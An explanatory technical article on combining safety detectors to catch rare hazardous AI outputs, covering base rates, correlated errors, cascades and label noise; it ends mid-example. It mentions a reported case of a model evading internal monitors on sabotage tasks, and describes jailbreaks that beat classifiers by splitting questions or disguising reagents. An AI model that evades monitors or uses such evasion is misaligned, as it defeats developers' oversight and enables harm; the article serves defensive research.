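# Ensembles of detectors for rare hazardous AI outputs

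## Rare hazards and the detectors that watch for them

An ensemble of detectors is a set of programs that each examine what an AI model produces. A developer combines their scores or votes into a single decision to flag an output or let it pass. AI companies use ensembles to catch hazardous outputs, which are responses or actions that could cause serious harm, such as workable instructions for a chemical weapon or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by using software tools) breaking into someone else's computers. Almost everything a widely used model produces is harmless, so a detector may have to find a few dozen hazardous outputs among millions. It is of little use if it also stops thousands of people doing ordinary work.

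### What developers watch for

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, distinguishes two ways a model that is good at hacking could cause severe harm. A malicious user may get the model to attack a well-protected system, or the model may take unauthorized actions without a malicious user.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe safeguards against weapons help built at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. They argue that an amateur gains real ability from a model only if its answers are reliable (the amateur cannot check them), cover nearly all the steps where the amateur needs help, and are specific and correct. They therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on the great majority of questions in a domain. Their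 written rules for the detectors list both permitted and forbidden topics. For example, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Because both lists include chemistry, a detector that reacted only to the subject would fail.

Harmful actions by agents are harder to identify because the harm may lie in a sequence of steps. The monitoring system described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) examines an agent's tool use, its available reasoning and its activity as a whole. It checks for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

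### When a detector can act

A detector can act before the model starts to answer, while it is answering, or afterwards. Anthropic's 2025 system did the first two. An input classifier read the prompt and could block it. An output classifier estimated, at every token (a word or piece of a word), how likely the full response was to be harmful, and the system cut the response off once the estimate passed a threshold. OpenAI's help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes a further automated check that may run before a product returns a response.

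Acting early can prevent more harm, but it gives the detector less evidence to go on. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up to its 2025 design, reports two ways attackers got around that design. Some split a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program, so the prompt looked harmless until the model put the pieces together. Others told the model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling reagents "food flavorings", which left the output classifier with text that made sense only alongside the prompt. The remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the response together with the prompt as the response is generated.

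A detector can prevent an agent's harmful act only if it flags the danger beforehand; after that, it can only report the act. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from King's College London and partner institutions, contains 1,000 paired records of step-by-step work, half of them leading to an unethical act, and gives the monitor only the steps before the act. In one example, a university admissions process includes publishing criteria, revising the weights of a scoring rubric and discussing applicants' fit with faculty. Each step looks proper, but together they prepare the way for admitting pre-selected candidates. Human judges averaged 0.907 on the benchmark's F1 measure, which combines recall and precision (both explained below), after the researchers dropped the weakest judges. Three sizes of Qwen3Guard, a family of language models specialised in safety classification, scored between 0.175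 and 0.261. A simple classifier on the internal activations of another model, Llama 3.3 70B, reached 0.774, with the advantage of having learned from labelled examples of the task. That is only modestly better than the 0.667 a monitor would get on an evenly split set by calling every record unethical.

### What a flag sets off

The mildest consequence of a flag is another check. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the first detector in Cunningham and colleagues' system sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second detector, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. After OpenAI's extra check, the product either continues the response or withholds it, and the notice that users see does not by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation. For Astra, a flag for unauthorized behaviour can pause a task. Users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may then have to review the action before the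 task continues, while a task running through OpenAI's API stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes affect legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

More serious alarms involve people. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes a procedure in which blocking an unsafe-looking response also triggers automated review, and human review when necessary. Users who misuse the models can lose their accounts. For its own training runs and evaluations, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If the monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, and the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag was false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it covers. Since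 a false alarm can cause anything from a short delay to a halted training run, the number of false alarms a developer can tolerate depends on the response they trigger.

### Scores, thresholds and the base rate

A detector gives each output a score for how likely it is to be hazardous. The developer picks a threshold, and the system flags every output that scores above it. Four proportions describe the result:

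- The base rate is the share of all outputs that are hazardous.
- Recall is the share of hazardous outputs that the detector flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that the detector flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are in fact hazardous.

Lowering the threshold raises recall and the false-alarm rate together, so a recall figure means little without the false-alarm rate that goes with it.

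Suppose that a model produces 10 million outputs, of which 100 are hazardous, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. A detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate catches 90 of the 100. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless outputs, which is about 10,000. Precision is 90 / (90 + 10,000), or about 0.9%. If the false-alarm rate were 0.001%, there would be about 100 false alarms and precision would be about 47%. In general:

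precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 10 million outputs | Precision at 90% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 47% | 33% |
| 0.0001% | about 10 | 90% | 83% |

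Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold raises precision almost tenfold, as long as false alarms still far outnumber correct detections after the cut. A drop in recall from 90% to 50% means the detector misses many more hazards, but it lowers precision by less than half.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that software that watches computer systems for break-ins is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, rather than its ability to recognise intrusions. He imagined a small installation that logs a million audit records and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be genuine. With a more realistic recall of 70%, about 58% would be genuine. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the figure falls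 to around 2%, even with perfect recall. In the published test results he collected, a few detectors came near his requirement, and several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high.

Axelsson also argued that a security officer who finds that most alarms are false will learn to ignore them all, even the real ones. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to support this, and relied instead on studies of operators in power stations, mills and large ships. From these he inferred that most people lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. He also assumed his base rate, as he acknowledged, and his percentages depend on it. With ten times as many intrusions, the 66% would be about 95%.

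The same argument applies to AI outputs, except that an automatic block needs no human attention, so a developer can tolerate much lower precision there than in a queue for human reviewers. The system of Sharma and colleagues added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on Anthropic's production traffic, which would be 38,000 extra refusals in 10 million. Its successor's 0.05% would be 5,000. If hazards were as rare as in the example above, at most 100 of those 5,000 refusals, or 2%, could be warranted. Users might accept that, but a team investigating every case would find nothing in at least 49 out of 50.

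The absence of a flag carries little information either, because when nearly all outputs are harmless, an unflagged output is almost certainly harmless however bad the detector is. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here, since a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.999% of the outputs in the example correctly.

The unit of counting also matters, a problem Axelsson raised and left open. A streaming detector produces a score at every token, and one high score is enough to stop a response. With a false-alarm rate of one in a million per token, a 1,000-token response could have a false-alarm rate as high as one in a thousand.

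All these figures presuppose that a grader, the person or model that judges outputs afterwards, can tell which ones were hazardous. Cunningham and colleagues use language models as graders. The models check a response against a list of technical details, and the response counts as harmful if it meets at least half as many criteria as the answer of a model without safeguards. With a stricter cut-off, fewer of the same responses would count as hazardous. Human graders also disagree with each other. In *PreAct-Bench*, their agreement averaged 0.464 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in the data that developers use to train or test a detector, and when true positives are this scarce, a few wrong labels can outnumber them.

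### Kinds of detector and ways to combine them

A guard model is a separate language model that a developer trains or instructs to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Examples include Llama Guard, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard. A probe is a far smaller classifier that uses the monitored model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute as it generates text. In its simplest form, a probe multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Because the monitored model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

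In a cascade, a detector that uses little compute screens every output and passes suspicious ones to a detector that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, traces the idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on finding objects in images, in which a low-compute first layer rejected the vast majority of negative examples. The developer can set the first threshold low because a flag at that stage leads only to a second check. But hazardous outputs that the first stage misses never reach the second, so a cascade's recall cannot exceed that of its first stage.

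An ensemble combines the scores or votes of several detectors, its members, into one decision. A system can be both a cascade and an ensemble. Anthropic's system is a cascade that takes a weighted average of both detectors' scores for the cases that reach its second stage. Members can be of different kinds, like a probe and a guard model, or copies of one design trained differently. In bagging, each member trains on its own random resample of the same data. In boosting, members train one after another, and the training of each emphasizes the examples that earlier members got wrong.

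How much combining detectors helps depends on why they err. Statisticians divide a detector's error into bias and variance. Variance is the random part, which makes some of a detector's mistakes change when it is retrained on a different sample of data. Bias persists through every retraining, and similar detectors share it. Averaging detectors cancels some of the variance, by an amount that depends on their error correlation (the degree to which they err on the same inputs), but does not reduce the bias they share. In the case of the disguised reagents, ten output-only classifiers, each trained on its own resample of the data, would share an error because they would all receive the phrase about food flavorings without the prompt that explains it. An exchange classifier added as an eleventh member would at least receive that prompt.

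### What pooling could gain

Suppose two detectors each have 90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and a system flags an output only when both detectors do. If their errors were independent, the joint false-alarm rate would be 0.1% × 0.1%, or 0.0001%, which is ten false alarms in 10 million outputs. Recall would fall to 81%, and precision would rise from 0.9% to about 89%. If the two detectors made exactly the same errors, the second would change nothing. The errors of real pairs probably overlap in part, since a legitimate question about toxins is likely to trigger both detectors. Sharma and colleagues compare their safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover, but the comparison applies only to the extent that the holes are in different places.

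A developer could also spend the effort on a single stronger monitor or on improving the model's own refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Another option is adversarial training, which uses attacks as training data, including those found through red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Developers can also directly estimate, before release, how often a model will fail. These approaches can be combined. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats monitoring as an additional layer behind the model's training, but it also reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. A developer needs to know whether pooling detectors raises recall at the very low false-alarm rates that rare hazards demand,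 and whether it does so by more than the same effort would achieve in one of these other ways.

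## What averaging several detectors changes

The simplest way to combine detectors is to average their scores. The average varies less than the individual scores, so fewer harmless outputs score as high as hazardous ones, and the developer can lower the threshold without causing more false alarms. How much this helps depends on the number of detectors and, much more, on how correlated their errors are.

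### The variance of an average

A detector gives some harmless outputs higher scores than others because some resemble hazardous outputs more closely. The variance of these scores, s², measures how widely they scatter around their average, and its square root, s, is the standard deviation. Suppose that an ensemble has M members, that each member's scores on harmless outputs have the same variance, and that every pair of members has the same error correlation, r. If r is 0, a high score from one member carries no information about the scores of the others, and if r is 1, the scores rise and fall together exactly.

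The variance of a sum equals all the individual variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. Here there are M variances of s² and M(M − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing the sum by M, to get the mean, divides its variance by M²:

variance of the mean = [Ms² + M(M − 1)rs²] / M² = s²[r + (1 − r)/M]

The formula is easier to understand if one splits each member's error into a part that all members share, with variance rs², and a private part, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging five scores cuts the variance of the private part to a fifth, because positive and negative errors largely cancel, but it leaves the shared part unchanged, because that error is the same in every score. With r = 0.5, averaging two members removes a quarter of the variance and averaging five removes 40%, but no ensemble can remove more than half.

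*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which studies how to combine the scores of several models, gives an equivalent expression for the best weighted combination of equally accurate members. The plain average already performs as well as that combination, so adjusting the weights cannot help as long as the members are equally accurate and equally correlated.

The common error includes the members' shared bias and, if they all learned from the same examples, chance peculiarities of those examples. To estimate r, a developer has to compare the members' scores separately among harmless outputs and among hazardous outputs, because in a mixture of the two, the scores of accurate detectors correlate strongly simply because the detectors are accurate.

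### A worked example

Suppose that each detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for both harmless and hazardous outputs, and that hazardous outputs score 3 standard deviations higher on average. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires a threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the harmless average. This is slightly above the hazardous average, so a single detector flags about 46% of hazardous outputs.

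Averaging leaves the distance between the two class averages at 3 and narrows the scatter around each. With five members and r = 0.5, the standard deviation falls to √0.6, or 0.77, which makes the distance 3 / 0.77 = 3.87 of the new, smaller units. The threshold still lies 3.09 units above the harmless average, which is now 0.78 units below the hazardous one, and 78% of a normal distribution lies above that point. In general, with Φ(x) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below x:

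recall = Φ( 3 / √(r + (1 − r)/M) − 3.09 )

For a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, 4.26 takes the place of 3.09.

| Ensemble | Recall at a 0.1% false-alarm rate | Recall at a 0.001% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 46% | 10% |
| Five, r = 0.9 | 52% | 13% |
| Five, r = 0.5 | 78% | 35% |
| Five, r = 0 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| Unlimited number, r = 0.9 | 53% | 14% |
| Unlimited number, r = 0.5 | 88% | 49% |

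Most of the gain comes from the first few members. At r = 0.5 and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, two members reach 65% recall, three reach 72% and ten reach 83%. Lowering the correlation raises recall more than adding members does. Five members with r = 0.3 would reach 92%, which is more than any number of members can reach at r = 0.5.

The stricter false-alarm rate matters for human review. In the earlier example of 10 million outputs containing 100 hazards, a rate of 0.001% means about 100 false alarms. At that rate, one detector would catch about 10 of the hazards. The average of five detectors at r = 0.5 would catch about 35, which is a large improvement but still misses nearly two thirds of them.

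### Why real scores may behave worse

These figures depend on the extreme upper tail of the harmless scores, where a developer has few examples and the scores are least likely to follow a normal distribution. Most real traffic has nothing to do with weapons or hacking, but a small part consists of legitimate questions about toxins, vaccines or exploit code, and every detector in the ensemble may give those high scores.

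Suppose every detector scores the same 0.5% of harmless outputs exactly as it scores hazardous ones. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 0.1%, the system can flag at most a fifth of these harmless outputs, and therefore at most a fifth of hazardous outputs, since their scores are the same. Under the other assumptions of the example, a single detector would have about 19% recall, and five detectors with otherwise independent errors would have 20%. The formula is still correct for the scatter within each group, but recall is now limited by the detectors' shared inability to tell the two groups apart.

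A correlation measured over all harmless traffic can hide this, because it mostly reflects how members score ordinary outputs. Correlations between pairs also do not determine how often all members fail together, a result by Chen that *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites. Suppose three detectors each miss half of the hazardous outputs, and any two of them both miss a quarter, so that every pair is uncorrelated. All three could still miss anywhere from 0 to 25% of the hazardous outputs together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) draws a similar caution from a 2003 study by Kuncheva and Whitaker, who compared many measures of how much classifiers differ and found that these measures track an ensemble's accuracy only imperfectly. A developer therefore has to test the combined system itself.

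Attackers make shared errors a more serious problem. According to the same work on evaluator ensembles, the error component common to all members shifts the ensemble's mean, so a search for outputs with favourable scores can exploit it. Someone who keeps rewording a request until it passes is conducting such a search. A rewording that exploits a weakness in only one of five detectors moves the average by a fifth of the change in that detector's score, while one that exploits the common error moves the average by the full amount.

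### Voting and flagging on a single alarm

Instead of averaging, a system can flag an output if any member flags it. Each member then needs a higher threshold, because the false alarms add up. For a total false-alarm rate of 0.1% with five independent members, each may have a rate of only about 0.02%, which puts its threshold at 3.54 and its recall at 29%. The chance that at least one of the five flags a hazardous output is 1 − 0.71⁵, or about 82%, compared with 46% for one detector and 99.9% for averaging the same five. Five scores just below their thresholds are together strong evidence of a hazard, but this rule doesn't flag the output unless at least one score crosses its threshold.

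Averaging weakens detection when members specialise. Suppose each of the five responds to a different kind of hazard, such as nerve agents or network intrusion, and treats everything else as ordinary text. A hazardous output then raises one member's score, say by 5 standard deviations, and leaves the other four unchanged, so averaging dilutes the one useful score with four irrelevant ones.

| Rule, with five independent members and a 0.1% total false-alarm rate | Recall if all five respond (3 standard deviations each) | Recall if one responds (5 standard deviations) |
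|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | over 99.9% | 20% |
| Flag if a majority flags | 99% | 1% |
| Flag if all five flag | 95% | 0.4% |
| Flag if any one flags | 82.5% | 93% |

A developer can combine the rules, for example by averaging the scores of detectors for the same hazard and flagging an output if any of these averages is high. But each additional hazard uses up part of the permitted false alarms.

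Averaging can also lower recall when the detectors differ in quality. If a developer averages the single detector from the example with an independent one that separates the two classes by only 1 standard deviation, recall at a 0.1% false-alarm rate falls from 46% to 40%. Weighting the better detector three times as heavily raises recall to 53%. The weaker detector adds some information, but equal weights give its noise too much influence. Choosing the weights requires labelled hazardous examples, which are scarce.

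In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models answered 84.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to these correlated errors. Unequal quality probably contributed too, because the vote counted the weakest model as much as the best.

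### Ensembles for rare classes

Rare hazards also make detectors harder to train. If a developer has 50 hazardous examples and a million harmless ones, a detector that labels everything harmless is almost always right, so ordinary training can produce a detector that misses the hazards. A common remedy is to train on the 50 hazardous examples and a random 50 of the harmless ones. This balances the classes but discards 999,950 harmless examples, including many of the unusual ones that cause false alarms.

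Some ensembles recover the discarded data by drawing a new sample of common examples for each member. The balanced random forest of Chen, Liaw and Breiman (2004) uses decision trees, which classify an example by a series of yes-or-no tests. Each tree trains on a random resample of the rare class and an equally large random draw from the common one. EasyEnsemble, by Liu, Wu and Zhou (2009), gives each member all the rare examples and a different subset of the common ones. BalanceCascade, from the same paper, trains its members in sequence and, after each step, removes the common examples that the existing members already classify correctly. Later members therefore concentrate on the difficult common examples, including any mislabelled ones, as in boosting.

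In all of these designs, the members train on different harmless examples, but their hazardous examples come from the same 50. Suppose, as a simple case, that a detector learns by estimating how far the average hazardous example lies from the average harmless one on some feature, and that the feature has variance v within each class. With 50 examples of each, each average has a sampling variance of v/50, so the estimated distance has a variance of 2v/50. Half of this variance comes from the hazardous examples, which all members share, and half comes from the harmless examples, which differ between members. The members' errors therefore have a correlation of 0.5, and averaging more members cannot bring the variance below v/50.

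A single detector that used the 50 hazardous examples and all million harmless ones would have almost the same variance as the ensemble, v/50 + v/1,000,000. So the ensemble only recovers the information that balancing threw away. Resampling the hazardous examples, as the balanced forest does, makes the trees differ more, but averaging them cannot add information that the original 50 lack. To halve the remaining variance, the developer has to find 50 more hazardous examples.

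These members also train as though half of all outputs were hazardous, so their scores greatly overstate the probability that an output in real traffic is hazardous. A developer has to set the threshold on a sample in which hazardous outputs are as rare as they are in real traffic.

### Where the differences between members come from

According to the formula, averaging helps more when the detectors' errors are less correlated, so a developer needs to know what makes detectors err differently. The easiest way to get different detectors is to train the same design repeatedly, each time with a new random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. For language models, early evidence on how well this works comes from reward models, which score a response by how much people would prefer it. Developers use these scores to train a language model or to pick the highest-scoring of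 many candidate responses (best-of-n). Both procedures favor high scores, including those that are too high by mistake. If a developer takes either procedure too far, the score keeps rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data, varying only the seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement, and in some experiments they mislabelled 25% of the data to imitate disagreement between human annotators. They compared three ways of combining the models' scores, which were to take the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. With best-of-n,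 the ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimization, but the other two rules did not. A low reward corresponds to a high hazard score, so taking the lowest reward is like flagging an output if any detector flags it.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensemble members should differ from pretraining onward or only in fine-tuning. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, using a different seed and therefore a different sample of text for each copy, and then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task. The resulting reward models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. But when used to pick the best of 16 new responses, two models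 from different pretraining runs chose different responses more than half the time on two of the tasks. In a summarization task, responses chosen by a single reward model of the largest size beat those of the original language model 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble whose members differed only in the fine-tuning seed reached 87.3%, and one whose members were pretrained separately reached 90%.

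Even separately pretrained members shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model for helpfulness against such an ensemble, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length. All the members rewarded these habits, so averaging could not correct them. The study also found little difference between combination rules, though the mean was usually the best or close to it, and taking the lowest score did worse overall. These results are more pessimistic than those of Coste and colleagues, and probably a better guide to detectors, because they are based on human preferences. In the earlier study, a single model produced all the labels, and the label noise came from random flips, the kind of error that averaging handles best.

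Later work has looked for ensemble members that need less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three scoring layers on one shared network performed about as well as three separate reward models, which would be expected if separate fine-tuning added little variety. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of scoring layers. LoRA adapters are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged.

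Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much variety is lost when members share part of their training. Their measure, the spread, is the average prediction error of the members minus the prediction error of the pooled ensemble, so it equals the benefit of pooling. They trained small language models along a common path, let copies branch off at different points, and compared these with models trained separately from the start. If b is the amount of training before the branch and T the total, then:

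share of the spread lost ≈ 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

Ensemble members that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the spread. By extrapolation, members that separate only for the last tenth of training lose about 82%. LoRA adapters trained from a late checkpoint had a quarter to a half of the spread of fully trained branches from the same point. The experiment tested next-token prediction, so the exact numbers may not hold for hazard detection. But guard models fine-tuned from one pretrained model separate very late, so they will probably share most of their errors.

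Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried to make the members more varied by penalising them for agreeing. This increased the spread but made each member worse, and the two effects largely cancelled. Giving each member a different part of the training data has a similar drawback. Coste and colleagues gave every reward model all the data because training on less made the models worse. A developer with only 50 hazardous examples to divide would see a larger drop in performance.

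Models from different companies or with different architectures can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they often gave the same wrong answer. A Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though nobody had publicly stated any connection between them. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. If the same is true of detectors, improving each detector will make pooling them less useful.

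Finally, detectors can differ in their input. The exchange classifier described earlier, for example, receives the prompt as well as the output. The monitored model's activations and the record of an agent's earlier actions can also provide evidence that is missing from the response. These differences do not ensure independent errors, because some harmless requests look suspicious in all of these inputs.

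### One larger model instead

A developer with enough compute to run five detectors could instead run one that is about five times as large. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue that neural-network ensembles offer little that a larger network does not. In one of their image-classification experiments, an ensemble of four small networks and a single wider network made almost equally good predictions. More surprisingly, the ensemble and the wider network improved on one small network for largely the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 across the test set and 0.76 across a newly collected one.

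Abe and colleagues also examined claims that ensembles cope better with unfamiliar data. Ensembles did outperform their individual members on such data, but only by as much as their higher accuracy on familiar data predicted. Mixing networks of different architectures did not change this. The researchers restrict their conclusion to neural networks and say it may not apply to methods such as random forests. They also acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always easy.

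An earlier paper, *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020), found that dividing one network into several independent smaller ones improves performance once the total memory budget is large enough. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' measurements partly support this for language models. In most of their comparisons at equal size or equal training compute, the single larger model still predicted text better than the ensemble, but the gap generally shrank with scale. In the families of public models they studied, a tenfold increase in size reduced the spread by about 24% to 37% and the total avoidable prediction error by an estimated 36% to 51%. Because the benefit of pooling declines more slowly than the benefit of further growth, extrapolating the fitted curves suggests that ensembles will eventually outperform single models. However, the estimate of avoidable error depends on an uncertain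 guess about how well a perfect model could do. On specialised material, such as chemical formulas and mathematical proofs, members disagreed more, and some ensembles already outperformed the single model.

Ensembles have a clearer advantage when data is scarce. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well different methods would do with only 200 million tokens of training text but unlimited computing power. Ever larger single models would approach a loss, or prediction error, of 3.43. Ensembles of ever more members, each with 300 million parameters, would approach 3.34, and an ensemble of only three already did better than 3.43. Repeating the estimates with other random seeds moved them by at most 0.02. The best ensembles, whose members fitted the training text more closely than is ideal for a single model, would approach 3.27. This makes sense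 if the additional errors mostly differ from member to member, so that averaging removes them.

Developers of hazard detectors are also short of data, at least of hazardous examples, so these results are encouraging. But loss measures average performance over ordinary text, and a lower loss may not mean higher recall at a false-alarm rate of 0.001%. Kim and colleagues also trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of that size. This weakens the case for running several models in production, since a developer could likewise use an ensemble to train one better detector.

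These comparisons are good evidence against running five copies of one guard model when a larger one is available at the same cost. But they all give the ensemble and the larger network the same input, so they do not show whether a larger guard model is better than adding a detector with access to different evidence. Experiments with language-model monitors in 2026 found that a few small monitors built in different ways detected more than a single monitor sampled repeatedly.

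## Training and grading with wrong labels

Developers train and test all detectors on examples labelled hazardous or harmless, so wrong labels can distort both training and testing.

### How a few errors outnumber the hazards

Suppose a data set contains a million outputs, of which 1,000 are hazardous. Annotators label all 1,000 correctly but mislabel 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones. As a result, 10,990 outputs are labeled hazardous, but 9,990 of them (91%) are harmless. A perfect detector would flag the 1,000 real hazards and nothing else, so a test against these labels would put its recall at 9%.

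A developer cannot even tell from the labels alone whether the data set contains any hazards. If it contained none and the annotators' error rate were 1.1%, there would be just as many "hazardous" labels. In *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) point out that one cannot in general determine the true base rate from corrupted labels, though a developer can estimate it under extra assumptions about how the errors arise.

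Errors in the other direction are fewer but affect the strictest tests. If annotators label 100 of the 1,000 hazards harmless, a perfect detector still flags them, and they count as false alarms. The measured false-alarm rate is then about 0.01%, ten times the 0.001% that human review might require. A developer who raises the threshold until the measured rate is 0.001% leaves only about 10 of the 100 above it. The mislabelled hazards score like the others, so the wrong test labels alone cause real recall to fall to about 10%.

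### Random errors and shared misreadings

Let p(x) be the true probability that an output with features x is hazardous. Suppose that annotators label a fixed share a of harmless outputs hazardous and a fixed share b of hazardous outputs harmless, whatever the output is about. An output can get a "hazardous" label by being hazardous and escaping the second error, or by being harmless and suffering the first:

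probability of a "hazardous" label = (1 − b)p(x) + a(1 − p(x)) = a + (1 − a − b)p(x)

As long as a and b add up to less than 1, this rises with p(x). A detector that learned the noisy probabilities perfectly would therefore rank outputs in the correct order, and only the threshold would need to change, as Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) showed in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. With a at 1% and b at 0, a developer who wants to flag every output with at least a 1% chance of being hazardous has to set the threshold at 1.99%. A threshold of 1% would flag all traffic, because even a certainly harmless output has a 1% chance of a "hazardous" label. If instead annotators missed 60% of hazards, a certainly hazardous output would score only 40%, and the usual threshold of 50% would flag nothing.

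Menon and colleagues proved a similar result for AUC, a common measure of ranking quality. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hazardous output scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random label errors pull every detector's AUC towards 0.5, the value for guessing. The detectors stay in the same order, but the differences between them become very small. With the 10,990 labels above, a detector with a true AUC of 0.99 would have a measured AUC of about 0.545, and one with a true AUC of 0.90 would have about 0.536, so a developer would need a much larger test set to tell them apart.

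Training becomes less efficient for the same reason. In the earlier example of a detector that estimates how far the average hazardous example lies from the average harmless one, the 9,990 random labelling errors move the average of the examples labelled hazardous 91% of the way towards the harmless average. The remaining distance is small compared with the sampling error, and the estimate from all 1,000 hazards is no more precise than one from about 90 correctly labelled hazards.

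This loss is extra variance, and averaging can remove some of it. In bagging, each example is missing from about 37% of the random resamples, so a wrong label affects only some of the members. That may help explain why the reward-model ensembles of Coste and colleagues gained more when a quarter of the labels were wrong. But members trained on the same labels still share many mistakes, which count as common error in the formula for correlated errors. Members whose labels came from different annotators would share fewer mistakes.

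Now suppose that the 9,990 errors have a common cause, such as annotators who read a rule against help with pathogens as covering ordinary questions about vaccines. Among vaccine questions, the noisy probability is close to 1 although the true probability is close to 0, so the ranking is wrong. Every member learns the same mistake, and more data from the same annotators reinforces it. Averaging leaves this bias unchanged. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution in Feature Space* (2022) also concludes, on theoretical grounds, that the harm depends on how the errors are distributed over the inputs and not only on how many there are.

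A misreading shared by the annotators is also hard to discover by testing. If the same annotators label the test set, a detector that flags every vaccine question gets close to 100% recall, while one that applies the rule correctly gets 9%. A developer choosing by test score would deploy the detector that misapplies the rule.

### Why boosting suffers most

Boosting gives more weight to examples where the ensemble disagrees with the label, including mislabelled examples that the ensemble classifies correctly. In AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, an example's weight is e^(−m), where the margin m is the ensemble's combined score, counted as positive if it agrees with the label and negative if it does not. Suppose that the ensemble correctly scores every harmless output at 3 in favour of "harmless", and that 1% of these outputs are mislabelled. Each correctly labelled output then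 has a weight of 0.05, and each mislabelled one has a weight of 20. The mislabelled outputs carry 80% of the total weight of the harmless outputs, so the next member trains mostly on the annotators' mistakes.

Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that milder weighting does not solve the problem. Their theorem covers algorithms that choose the members' voting weights to minimise a convex penalty on the margin, which never flattens out as an example moves further onto the wrong side. These algorithms include AdaBoost and its milder variants LogitBoost and MadaBoost. For any such penalty, and any rate of random label flips above 0 and below 50%, there is a data set that boosting classifies perfectly when trained on clean labels but gets half wrong when trained on the flipped ones.

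The data set has only four examples, all with the same correct label, say "hazardous". Each has two features, and there are two members, each of which outputs one of the features as its score. With w₁ and w₂ as their voting weights and γ as a small positive number, the examples are:

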